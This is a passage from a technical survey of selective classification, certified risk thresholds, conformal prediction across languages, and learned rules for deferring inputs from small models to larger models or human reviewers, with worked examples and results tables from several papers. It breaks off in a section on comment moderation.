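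In the example of 100 predictions, 9 of the 60 labels with confidence 0.95 were wrong, as were 14 of the 40 with confidence 0.70. If the maximum risk is 20%, the best policy accepts the first group and a random half of the second. That gives 80 answers with 16 expected errors, or 20%. The policy accepts some labels with a 35% chance of error because the limit applies to the average over all answers. An operator who wants each answer to have at most a 20% chance of error needs Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8, which accepts only the first group.

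### What ranking and calibration each contribute

The order of the confidences determines the risk–coverage curve. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that a strictly increasing correction $g$ leaves the curve unchanged, because $g(c) \ge g(\tau)$ exactly when $c \ge \tau$. For example, squaring every confidence in the table of ten predictions turns 0.71 into 0.50, and a threshold of 0.50 then accepts the same seven messages as before.

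Platt scaling is normally such a correction, but isotonic regression creates ties, which leave fewer places to put a threshold. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidences from 20.2 to 5.3 on average, and in the worst cases to one, so the only options were to answer everything or nothing. Rabanser and Papernot found that the reordering caused by temperature scaling made little difference. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE for three image networks but hardly changed the selective classification gap. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging their probabilities changes the order of the predictions.

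Rabanser and Papernot also propose checking whether a better ranking is possible by training a second model to predict the classifier's errors, as a correctness probe does. If the second model cannot predict them better than the classifier's confidence does, reordering the inputs would gain little. Any remaining gap then comes from other causes, such as ambiguous inputs or a classifier too simple for the task.

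Calibration makes it possible to estimate the risk at a threshold without new labels. If the classifier is calibrated,

$$\text{risk}(\tau) = 1 - E[c \mid c \ge \tau]$$

so the expected risk is one minus the average confidence of the accepted labels. In the example of 100 predictions, a threshold of 0.8 accepts the 60 labels with confidence 0.95. The uncorrected confidences imply a risk of 5%, while the corrected value of 0.85 gives the actual 15%. A calibrated threshold of 0.9 also implies an accuracy of at least 90% among the accepted labels, and usually more, since most of them have a confidence above the threshold.

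### Thresholds with a guarantee

An engineer can also set a threshold by counting errors on a calibration set, which does not require calibrated confidence. The count is subject to chance, however. If 5 of 100 accepted labels are wrong, the true risk could be well above 5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use an upper bound on the risk. With $n$ accepted calibration messages and $k$ errors among them, the bound is the value $b$ that solves

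$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound $b$ is the risk at which a sample of $n$ messages would contain $k$ or fewer errors with probability $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 0.05, 5 errors in 100 messages give a bound of 10.2%, and no errors in 100 give 3.0%. To certify a risk of at most 10%, the business needs at least 29 accepted messages with no errors, and for 1% it needs at least 299.

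These figures apply to a threshold chosen in advance. An engineer who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the one with the best results is more likely to be misled by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the required numbers of error-free messages rise from 29 to 57 and from 299 to 597. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which applies such guarantees to a system that checks mathematical answers by formal proof, also describes choosing the threshold on one set of labelled examples and computing the bound on another, which makes the correction unnecessary.

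Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the correction small by using binary search to find the threshold, which takes only 13 trials for 5,000 examples. They correct for those 13 trials, but a stricter correction would count every threshold the search could have reached, because the results of earlier trials determine which threshold is tried next. They tested the method on an image classifier with about 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 images to choose each threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with $\delta$ set to 0.001.

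| Maximum risk | Coverage on new photographs | Risk on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

The method works with any confidence score, because the bound depends only on how many accepted labels are wrong. If wrong labels often score as high as correct ones, coverage will be low or no threshold will be acceptable.

Shen applied certified thresholds to small language models that would run on private hardware and pass difficult questions to a person. Shen tested eleven models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Each model stated a confidence with its answer. For each model and question set, Shen used 200 labelled questions to fit Platt scaling and choose the threshold, with $\delta$ at 0.05.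 Using the same questions for both is safe because Platt scaling does not change the order of the confidences, but it would not be safe with isotonic regression, which uses the labels to decide which confidences to merge.

With a maximum risk of 20%, only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set had a certified threshold.

| Model and questions | Coverage | Risk on test questions |
|---|---|---|
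| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a maximum error rate of 10%, no combination qualified, although Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only about 8% of the ARC test questions. The calibration sets were too small to confirm such a low rate. If 16 of 200 answers are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is about 12%, even before the correction for trying several thresholds. The stated confidences also did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66, so abstaining removed few errors.

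### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees assume that the calibration messages and later messages are independent draws from the same source. The calibration labels must also be correct, and the system, including any prompt, must not change after the engineer computes the bound. Even then, the guarantee can fail with probability $\delta$ because the calibration set happens to be unrepresentative.

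Shen chose thresholds on one question set, ARC-Challenge, for a maximum risk of 20%, then applied them to another, TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit there, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a separate temperature for each question set reduced the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but its coverage fell from 99% to 35%. For Llama3.1-8B, the excess stayed at about 30 points because the model's confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

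A guarantee on the average risk also doesn't determine how errors are spread across groups of messages. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, chose a single threshold to limit the risk to 10%. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions in the test set, the risk exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials.

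The single threshold was not fully reliable even without such a change. For Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, the measured risk exceeded 10% in 11% of 500 random splits, although $\delta$ was 0.05. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. Two other causes seem likely. The procedure tried 100 thresholds without correcting for choosing among them, and the error rate on about 500 answered test questions can exceed 10% by chance even when the true risk is lower.

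Their remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each group and divide $\delta$ by the number of groups, so that all the bounds hold at the same time. They test each question against the threshold of its most specific group first, then against a broader group's threshold if it does not pass. On ARC-Challenge, the groups were three levels of difficulty.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Risk, one threshold | Risk, group thresholds |
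|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Group thresholds nearly eliminated the violations, but the system abstained on many questions it could have answered within the risk limit. Its average risk was about 2%, while the limit was 10%.

### Questions from unfamiliar sources

The standard test of selective prediction on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar text comes from Kamath, Jia and Liang's *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, where the model answers a question by marking a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. Each test combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which included trivia and questions about news articles. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of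 those from the other datasets.

At a softmax confidence of 0.6, about 80% of the question-answering model's answers to familiar SQuAD questions were right, compared with about 45% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. This difference in accuracy at the same confidence is called grouping loss. It distorts the ranking, because a threshold that accepts a familiar question at 0.6 also accepts an unfamiliar one that the model is much more likely to get wrong. Mixing the two kinds of question caused the problem. When the test contained only one kind, softmax confidence did about as well as the best alternative that Kamath and colleagues compared with it.

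That alternative was a random forest that predicts whether the model's answer is right. Its seven inputs were the passage length, the answer length and the five highest probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it either on SQuAD alone or on SQuAD and one of the other datasets, never the one used in the test. The table gives the largest share of questions each method could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over the combinations of datasets.

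| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Random forest, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Random forest, SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average of 30 runs with random parts off | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Unfamiliar examples helped the random forest even though they came from a different source than the test questions. The average of 30 runs did slightly better but took 30 times as much computation. The variance of those runs, the kind of measure the Amazon system used, did much worse, with 24.5% coverage at 80% accuracy.

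Abstaining on every unfamiliar question would also discard many correct answers. If labelled examples from the new source are available, retraining the model on them works better than using them to train the random forest.

These figures are optimistic because they use the best threshold for each test set, while a business would have to choose its threshold beforehand. On SQuAD alone, the model already reaches 80% accuracy by answering every question, so a threshold chosen there would not exclude any. On the mixed test, answering every question would give only about 60% accuracy.

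### One threshold for many languages

In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (September 2026) repeat the comparison of single and group thresholds for text classification, with languages as the groups. They consider organisations in poorer countries that run one inexpensive classifier for many languages and have people check the uncertain cases. Their classifier is a logistic regression on words and character sequences that trains in minutes on one processor core. They use two datasets, MasakhaNEWS and AfriSenti. MasakhaNEWS has news articles on seven topics in 16 languages. AfriSenti has tweets labelled by sentiment in 12 languages, plus Oromo and Tigrinya, for which the classifier had no training tweets.

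They set the threshold by split conformal prediction, which gives each text a set of plausible labels. For each of $n$ calibration texts, the program computes one minus the probability of the correct label and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. With a target error rate of $\alpha$, it takes the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and calls it $\hat{q}$. The set for a new text contains every label with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If calibration texts and new texts are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The system acts on a label only if it is the only one in the set.

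With 99 calibration texts and $\alpha$ at 0.1, $k$ is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.7, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.3. The message about the double charge, with probabilities of 0.79, 0.18, 0.02 and 0.005, gets a single label and an automatic answer. A message with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 for two intents gets both labels and goes to a person.

An automatic label can be wrong only when the set misses the correct label, so at most 10% of all texts can get a wrong automatic label. This is a weaker guarantee than a limit on selective risk. If the system defers 60% of the texts, wrong labels on 10% of all texts would be a quarter of the automatic labels.

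With one threshold for all languages, the sets contained the correct label for 90.2% of news articles overall, as intended, but for 96.4% of those in Nigerian Pidgin and only 77.5% of those in Somali. A separate threshold for each language brought the share to between 89.1% and 91.0% for every language in both datasets. The table gives three of the worst cases under the single threshold. The column of wrong labels as a share of all texts can be calculated from the two columns before it.

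| Texts | Deferred, one threshold | Automatic labels that were right | Wrong automatic labels, share of all texts | Deferred, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali news | 9.5% | 79.5% | 18.6% | 42.9% |
| Oromo tweets | 90.7% | 33.8% | 6.2% | 96.8% |
| Tigrinya tweets | 83.2% | 37.6% | 10.5% | 95.0% |

With the single threshold, wrong labels exceeded the 10% limit on Somali news. With a separate threshold for Somali, 94.4% of the automatic labels were right, but people had to read more than four times as many articles. The guarantee is weak because it limits wrong labels as a share of all texts, rather than of those labelled automatically. On the Oromo tweets, that share stayed below 10% even though two thirds of the automatic labels were wrong, which is no better than guessing among three sentiments.

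Separate thresholds do not necessarily mean more work overall. The share of deferred news articles rose from 6.6% to 10.1%, while the share of deferred tweets fell from 59.4% to 58.4%. A fine-tuned encoder would probably defer fewer texts than this simple classifier. Vangala and Navya recommend 100 to 200 labelled texts per language. With only 20, the sets still contained the correct label about 90% of the time on average, but the standard deviation across random splits was 6 percentage points, compared with 2 for 200 texts. The online business could set separate thresholds for its product lines if it can tell which one each message concerns.

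Those labelled texts must come from the messages the system will actually receive. Vangala and Navya had split each language's texts at random into calibration and test halves, which makes them exchangeable. When they instead calibrated on AfriSenti's official development set and tested on its official test set, the overall share fell to 87.9%. The share for Moroccan Arabic fell to 79.8%, even with its own threshold.

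## When to pass an input to a stronger model

Abstaining has a fixed cost, such as a dollar for a member of staff to read the message, but how much deferring to a large model helps depends on whether that model classifies the message correctly. The call is wasted if both models would misclassify the message, and it does harm if only the small model would have been right. A good deferral rule therefore has to weigh each model's chance of being right before the large model runs.

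### The optimal rule

Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the best possible rule for two models that are already trained. Let $q_1(x)$ be the chance that the small model's label for message $x$ is right, and $q_2(x)$ the chance that the large model's label is right. Let $c$ be the cost of a call, measured in errors. If a misrouted message costs the business $5 and $c$ is 0.05, a call costs 25 cents. A rule $r$ sets $r(x) = 1$ to defer the message and $r(x) = 0$ to keep it. Its risk is

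$$R(r) = P(\text{small wrong}, r = 0) + P(\text{large wrong}, r = 1) + c\,P(r = 1)$$

Keeping message $x$ adds $1 - q_1(x)$ to the risk on average, and deferring it adds $1 - q_2(x) + c$. Deferring instead of keeping therefore changes the risk by $q_1(x) - q_2(x) + c$, which gives

$$R(r) = P(\text{small wrong}) + E\bigl[r(x)\,\bigl(q_1(x) - q_2(x) + c\bigr)\bigr]$$

The first term is the same for every rule. The second is smallest when the system defers exactly those messages for which the expression in the inner brackets is negative, that is, when

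$$q_2(x) - q_1(x) > c$$

The difference on the left is the gain from deferring. Its average over the deferred messages is the $\Delta$ in the earlier formula for a cascade's accuracy. The loss from a wrong decision about a message is the distance between its gain and $c$, so mistakes on messages near the boundary cause only small losses.

An operator may limit the share of messages that go to the large model instead of putting a price on each call. The best rule then defers the messages with the largest gains until it reaches the limit. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, each limit corresponds to some value of $c$.

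At 25 cents per thousand calls and $5 per error, Claude's fee alone amounts to a $c$ of 0.00005, which is negligible. The business should then defer nearly every message that Claude is more likely than RoBERTa to get right. It should not defer every message, because RoBERTa was right more often than Claude on messages with a known intent.

### Three messages

Suppose $c$ is 0.05, and the two models have these chances of being right about three messages:

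| Message | Small model | Large model | Gain | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a long complaint that ends with a double charge | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | defer |
| B: "It still hasn't come" | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.02 | keep |
| C: "I've lost my card" | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 | keep |

The large model classifies long messages more accurately, so for message A the gain is well above the cost. Message B is ambiguous, and the large model has no more information about what the customer means, so a call would cost 0.05 and gain only 0.02. Yet a rule that uses only the small model's confidence would defer B first, because B has the lowest confidence of the three. If the business could afford only one call, that rule would gain 0.02 correct labels on average instead of 0.20.

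A confidence cutoff of 0.85 would defer both A and B, which is right for A but leads to an expected loss of 0.03 for B. If the small model were overconfident and gave A a confidence of 0.92, it would handle A itself, at an expected loss of 0.90 − 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.15. Calibration would correct this mistake but not the decision to defer B, because the small model's confidence of 0.55 for B is already accurate.

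With more than two options, the best choice is the one with the lowest sum of error probability and cost, with cost measured in errors. Suppose a member of staff can look up the order and is right 95% of the time, at a cost of $1, which is equivalent to 0.2 errors. For message B, the sum is 0.45 for the small model, 0.48 for the large model and 0.25 for the person, so the system should send B straight to the person. By the same calculation, A should go to the large model and C should stay with the small one.

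### When the small model's confidence is enough

If the large model were right about every message with probability 0.90, the gain would be $0.90 - q_1(x)$. With $c$ at 0.05, the system should defer whenever $q_1(x)$ is below 0.85, and the cutoff in the example would be the best possible rule. This is Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for deferring.

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is sufficient. A threshold on $q_1$ achieves the same accuracy as the optimal rule at every deferral rate if $q_1$ and $q_1 - q_2$ put the messages in the same order, which means that the gain rises as the small model's chance of being right falls. The large model can also do worse on harder messages, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly than the small model's. For example, if $q_2$ is $0.5 + 0.5q_1$, the gain is $0.5 - 0.5q_1$, which rises as $q_1$ falls. Messages A and B violate the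 condition because B has both the lower $q_1$ and the smaller gain.

The condition applies to the true chance $q_1$. As with abstention, the reported confidence has to rank messages by $q_1$, but it does not need to be calibrated if the engineer uses labelled messages to set the threshold.

There is some evidence that text classifiers come close to meeting the condition. In *Predicting on the Edge*, Narayan, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned versions of the language model T5 with 60 million to 3 billion parameters on tasks that included film reviews, product reviews and questions sorted by topic. The larger models' gains were mostly on the texts the smallest model was least certain about. When the smallest model was confident but wrong, the largest was usually wrong too. On the topic questions, the models were about equally accurate until the smallest model's accuracy fell below roughly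 75%.

On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, sending the largest model only the 15% that the smallest model was least certain about gave higher accuracy than sending it every comment. The largest model was slightly worse than the smallest on comments the smallest was certain about, so deferring those lowered accuracy. Cascades, which defer only some inputs, beat the large model alone more often when the two models had similar accuracy and disagreed on more texts.

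A score that is better at finding the small model's errors is not always better at identifying texts that a larger model would classify better. Narayan and colleagues found that the uncertainty of a single copy of the small model identified these texts better than the average uncertainty of several retrained copies. How often the copies disagreed about the label was a better guide than either, but measuring it requires running several copies.

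### Where confidence alone fails

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the first model's confidence can rank inputs in the wrong order for deferral, and they test each with image classifiers. They compare a confidence threshold with learned rules, which are small models trained to predict, from the first model's output, how much deferring would help.

In the first situation, the second model is a specialist. In the experiment, the small network learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The larger one trained on every image in the 119 dog classes and a varying share of the other images. When that share was 100%, a rule that compared both networks' confidences was hardly better than a threshold on the small network's confidence.

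When the share was 4% or 2%, the comparison rule clearly beat the confidence threshold, which kept sending the specialist pictures of other things because the small network was unsure about them. The comparison rule has to run both networks on every image, so it only shows how much room there is for improvement. The learned rules need only the small network, and they also beat the threshold, especially when the system deferred few images.

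A general-purpose language model can be better than a classifier on only some kinds of input. In Rodrigues and Vas's test, Claude beat RoBERTa only on messages that belonged to no intent. When RoBERTa's confidence is low, it may therefore be worth deferring messages that fit no intent but keeping those for which RoBERTa gives similar probabilities to two intents it learned from the company's own examples.

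Noisy labels cause a different problem. If staff have used "refund status" and "return status" almost interchangeably, no model can predict which one they chose, so the small model's confidence is low and the large model does no better. Jitkrittum and colleagues simulated this by giving random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then training networks with 8 and 14 layers. Many of the images that the confidence threshold deferred came from the noisy classes. The learned rules did not defer images with extremely low confidence, and were more accurate than the threshold over a wide range of deferral rates. One learned rule also did much better than the threshold on a version of Mini-ImageNet with a noise rate of 60%, where the experimenters had not added the label errors themselves.

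The third situation is distribution shift. Here the training data contained 500 images for each common class and only 50 for each rare one, while the test data contained equal numbers from every class. The larger, 56-layer network was more accurate on the rare classes than the small, 8-layer one. A learned rule therefore deferred images from the rare classes to the larger network, and the benefit was clearest when most classes were rare. For the online business, a comparable shift would be a rare complaint that suddenly becomes common after a product recall.

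The paper reports these results as curves rather than single numbers and leaves the corresponding tests on text to later work. The confidence threshold did about as well as the learned rules in the versions without a specialist, noise or shift, and also on handwritten digits, which the second network classified almost perfectly.

Even when the small model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, its chance of being wrong (one minus the confidence) overstates how often calling the stronger model would help, because both models get some messages wrong. For message B, that chance is 0.45, but the gain from calling the stronger model is only 0.02. Jitkrittum and colleagues measured such an overestimate on ImageNet by comparing the confidence with how often the first network was wrong and the second was right.

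### Training a model to predict the gain

To build a learned rule, an engineer runs both models once on labelled messages that neither trained on. For each message, the program sets $z$ to 1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of $z$ over similar messages is the large model's gain in accuracy on them. A regression that minimises the squared error in predicting $z$ therefore estimates $q_2(x) - q_1(x)$, and the system defers when the estimate is above $c$.

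Another version predicts the large model's confidence and subtracts the small model's. This can fail when the large model is a specialist. For example, the network specialized in dogs was sometimes highly confident about images that did not show dogs. Predicting the probability that the large model assigns to the correct label avoids this problem.

The rule for deciding when to defer can be a very small network. Jitkrittum and colleagues used one with two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. Its inputs were the small model's predicted label, its ten highest probabilities and the entropy of all its probabilities. They trained it on 5,000 or 10,000 held-out images in a few minutes.

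$z$ is difficult to learn because it is noisy. Suppose that, in a group of 100 similar messages, only the large model is right on about 10 and only the small model is right on about 5. The estimated gain is 0.05, but its standard error is nearly 0.04, so the true gain could easily be zero. With so much noise, even a small network can overfit. In the dog experiment, the learned rule overfit when the second network had also seen 8% of the other images, which made that network's advantage harder to predict. The rule did well on its training data but failed on new images.

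A learned rule also adds nothing if the large model's errors are unpredictable. Its best estimate of the large model's accuracy is then the same for every message, so the rule becomes a confidence threshold. It is also unlikely to help if the large model's probabilities are exactly right, because predicting them is then the same task the small model already performs when it estimates its own probabilities.

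In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) tested learned deferral rules on text, using two prompted FLAN-T5 models, which are versions of T5 trained to follow instructions. For each rule, they averaged the cascade's accuracy over all deferral rates. The table shows how far this average was above or below that of random deferral. In MNLI and ANLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and IMDb of film reviews.

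| Task | Probability of the small model's answer | Learned rule | Learned rule with internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | −2.6% | +10.4% | +12.2% |
| ANLI, first round | +4.6% | +6.6% | +12.5% |
| ANLI, second round | +0.7% | −0.2% | +4.4% |
| BoolQ | +2.6% | +2.8% | +4.6% |
| IMDb | +1.2% | +1.2% | +1.3% |

On MNLI, using the small model's own probability to choose which inputs to pass on was worse than choosing at random, while the learned rule was much better. On BoolQ and IMDb, the learned rule made almost no difference. The MNLI result may exaggerate the problem for ordinary classifiers, because FLAN-T5 writes its label as a series of tokens, and longer labels tend to get lower probabilities. A classifier with one softmax output per label does not have this bias.

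The last column adds internal vectors from both models, including one from the first decoder layer of the large model. These vectors helped on every task in the table, but a T5 decoder reads the output of its encoder, so the large model's whole encoder has to run before the system decides whether to run the rest. A business cannot use this method if the interface to its large model returns only text.

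### Estimating the large model's confidence before calling it

Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, trained a separate small network, with 86 million parameters, to predict from a question's text how likely the large model is to answer it correctly. The network makes this prediction without running any part of the large model. To create the training targets, they ran the large model once on a set of questions and sorted its answers into ten ranges of entropy. Each question's target was the share of correct answers in its range.

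This prediction and the small model's confidence come from different networks, so a difference of 0.05 between them may mean nothing. Warren and Dras therefore give both to a random forest instead of subtracting one from the other. The forest learns from labelled examples when the large model is right and the small one wrong. For the small model's confidence, they use the probabilities of the possible answers at many of its layers instead of only the last.

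They tested the method on multiple-choice questions, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the small model and the 70-billion-parameter version as the large one. The table gives the cascade's accuracy, averaged over all deferral rates. CSQA tests common sense. The last column uses the large model's actual confidence instead of its predicted confidence.

| Questions | Top probability | Small model's layers | Layers and predicted confidence | Layers and actual confidence |
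|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 77.6% | 78.9% | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| ARC, easy | 87.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| ARC, challenging | 70.8% | 71.6% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| MMLU | 54.1% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| CSQA | 50.3% | 51.9% | 51.7% | 52.8% |

Better information about the small model improved the cascade on all five datasets. Predicting the large model's confidence raised accuracy by up to one percentage point on three of them and lowered it slightly on the other two. On BoolQ, even using the large model's actual confidence did not help.

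A method that is only slightly more accurate on average can still save many calls to the large model. On the challenging ARC questions, the full method deferred 8.6% of the questions to match the accuracy that the cascade reached by deferring 20% with the top probability as its score. This cut the total computation by 29%. The largest saving, 42.5%, came on BoolQ, where the full method deferred 15% of the questions instead of 40%. Predicting the large model's confidence does not explain that saving, since the cascade did better on BoolQ without the prediction.

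The predictions were poorly calibrated, but they improved deferral on three sets. The random forest can use a score on any scale, as long as the score helps predict where the large model will succeed.

A business that uses Claude could train a similar predictor by sending Claude 5,000 old messages with known intents, for about $1.25. Claude returns only a label, so the predictor would learn from whether each label was right instead of from a share based on entropy. The predictor should also learn to recognize messages that only the small model gets right. Warren and Dras's random forest and the learned rules for FLAN-T5 treat those messages as if the models agreed on them, so they can overstate the gain from deferring.

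### Learning to defer

The methods so far leave the small model unchanged. In learning to defer, engineers train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can concentrate on inputs that the expert (the second model or person) handles badly.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) illustrates the benefit of training a classifier together with its deferral rule. The example has two groups of inputs, a classifier that can only draw a straight line, and an expert that is always right about the larger group. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and separates the labels in neither, while one trained with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. Mozannar and Sontag expect the benefit to be greatest when data or model capacity is limited, so it may be modest for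 a network as flexible as RoBERTa.

Their method treats deferral as an extra label. The network has one output for each of the $K$ labels and one for deferral, and a softmax turns all of them into probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and $p_\perp$. If $y$ is the correct label, the training loss is

$$L = -\ln p_y - [\text{expert right}]\,\ln p_\perp$$

where the bracket is 1 if the expert labelled the training example correctly and 0 otherwise. Let $\eta_k$ be the chance that label $k$ is correct for a given message. The expected loss for that message is

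$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \ln p_k - q_2 \ln p_\perp$$

The weights in front of the logarithms add up to $1 + q_2$. The loss is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights, so

$$p_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+q_2}, \qquad p_\perp = \frac{q_2}{1+q_2}$$

The system defers when $p_\perp$ is the highest output, which happens when $q_2$ is greater than the largest $\eta_k$. This is the optimal rule for $c = 0$. For message A, the top label gets 0.70/1.90, or 0.37, and deferral gets 0.90/1.90, or 0.47, so the system correctly defers.

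The trouble begins when an operator wants to know how likely the expert is to be right. Solving the last equation for that chance gives

$$q_2 = \frac{p_\perp}{1-p_\perp}$$

For message A, this is 0.47/0.53, or 0.90. But if the network's output for deferral is too high by only 0.05, the estimate becomes 1.10, which is impossible for a probability. Any output above one half gives an estimate above 1, and the softmax allows such outputs.

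In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert that was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The network's estimate of the expert's chance of being right was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. After they reduced those estimates to 1, the network's estimates still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.076.

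When calls are free, poor estimates can still lead to the right decision, because it depends only on which output is highest. When calls are limited, the sizes of the outputs matter too. Suppose the small model has a 0.31 chance of classifying a message correctly and the expert has a 0.50 chance. The gain from calling the expert is 0.19, slightly less than the 0.20 for message A. But the difference between the network's outputs is the gain divided by $1 + q_2$, which is 0.127 for this message and 0.105 for A. A system that ranked messages by that difference would send this message to the expert before A, even though A has the larger gain.

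Verma and Nalisnick's repair is to replace the softmax with one-against-all classifiers. Each output answers a separate yes-or-no question, and the deferral output answers whether the expert will be right:

$$q_2 \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g_\perp}}$$

where $g_\perp$ is the raw score for deferral. The estimate always lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns it with log loss, much as a correctness probe does. The new loss also leads to the optimal deferral rule if the network is flexible enough. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it reduced the ECE from 0.076 to 0.030. Its main drawback is that the label probabilities no longer sum to one.

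Verma and Nalisnick blamed the softmax for the problem. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced it instead to the symmetry of the loss. They prove that a loss of this type cannot keep the estimate within bounds, except by cutting off impossible values, if it treats the deferral output exactly like the label outputs. The label probabilities have to sum to one, whereas the expert's chance of being right can take any value from 0 to 1, whatever they are. Their own version applies an ordinary softmax to the labels alone and uses a different formula for the expert:

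$$q_2 \approx \frac{e^{g_\perp}}{e^{g_\perp} + \sum_{k} e^{g_k} - \max_k e^{g_k}}$$

This lies between 0 and 1, and it exceeds the top label's probability exactly when $g_\perp$ is the highest score. They compared the losses on tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language:

| Loss | System error | Tweets the classifier kept | ECE of the expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with deferral as an extra label | 8.7% | 70% | 0.040 |
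| One-against-all | 9.6% | 77% | 0.017 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 8.1% | 82% | 0.015 |

Both repairs more than halved the calibration error and left more tweets with the classifier. The difference in calibration between them is within the noise. A symmetric form of one-against-all, with estimates above 1 reduced to 1, had an ECE of 0.018 on the same tweets, so symmetry mattered less here than one might expect from the theorem.

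Calibrated estimates are also useful when the price of a call changes. With good estimates of both $q_1$ and $q_2$, the system can apply the rule $q_2 - q_1 > c$ at any price. An engineer can instead build the price into the training loss, but must then retrain when the price changes. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses such a loss, which adds a fixed amount for each call to the expert and a penalty for each of the expert's errors.

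Every learned rule is specific to the second model whose answers it was trained on. If a provider replaces that model, the business has to collect the new model's answers on labelled messages and fit the rule again. With joint training, the business may also have to retrain the classifier, because the classifier learned to rely on the old model's strengths.

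## Experiments with text classifiers that defer

Learned deferral rules need thousands of labelled messages that both models have answered. Three studies of text screening used a simpler rule and deferred whatever a single classifier was unsure about. In each study, the classifier chooses between two labels, such as toxic and harmless, and outputs a score $p$, the probability it gives to the label the screening is meant to catch. The classifier's confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. The studies identify uncertain cases in different ways, and each way requires the score to be accurate in different respects.

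### Comment moderation with limited reviewers

Many websites use a classifier to find toxic comments and have moderators read a small share of all comments. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) asked which comments the moderators should read. They fine-tuned BERT on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about 10% of which were toxic. They tested it on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites, where 2.5% were toxic.

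They computed the score in five ways: with ordinary BERT, with ten runs of one network, each with random parts switched off, with an ensemble of ten BERTs, with SNGP (the distance-aware network described earlier), and with an ensemble of SNGP networks. The simulated moderators always gave the correct label and could read between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

The usual practice is to review the comments with the highest toxicity scores first. The alternative is to start with the most uncertain ones, as measured by

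$$u = p(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at 0 and 1.

To compare the two orders, Kivlichan and colleagues needed a measure of how well the classifier and the moderators do together. Suppose the moderators read a share $\alpha$ of the comments, and the classifier had mislabelled a share $\text{RE}(\alpha)$ of those. Then

$$\text{joint accuracy} = \text{classifier's accuracy} + \alpha\,\text{RE}(\alpha)$$

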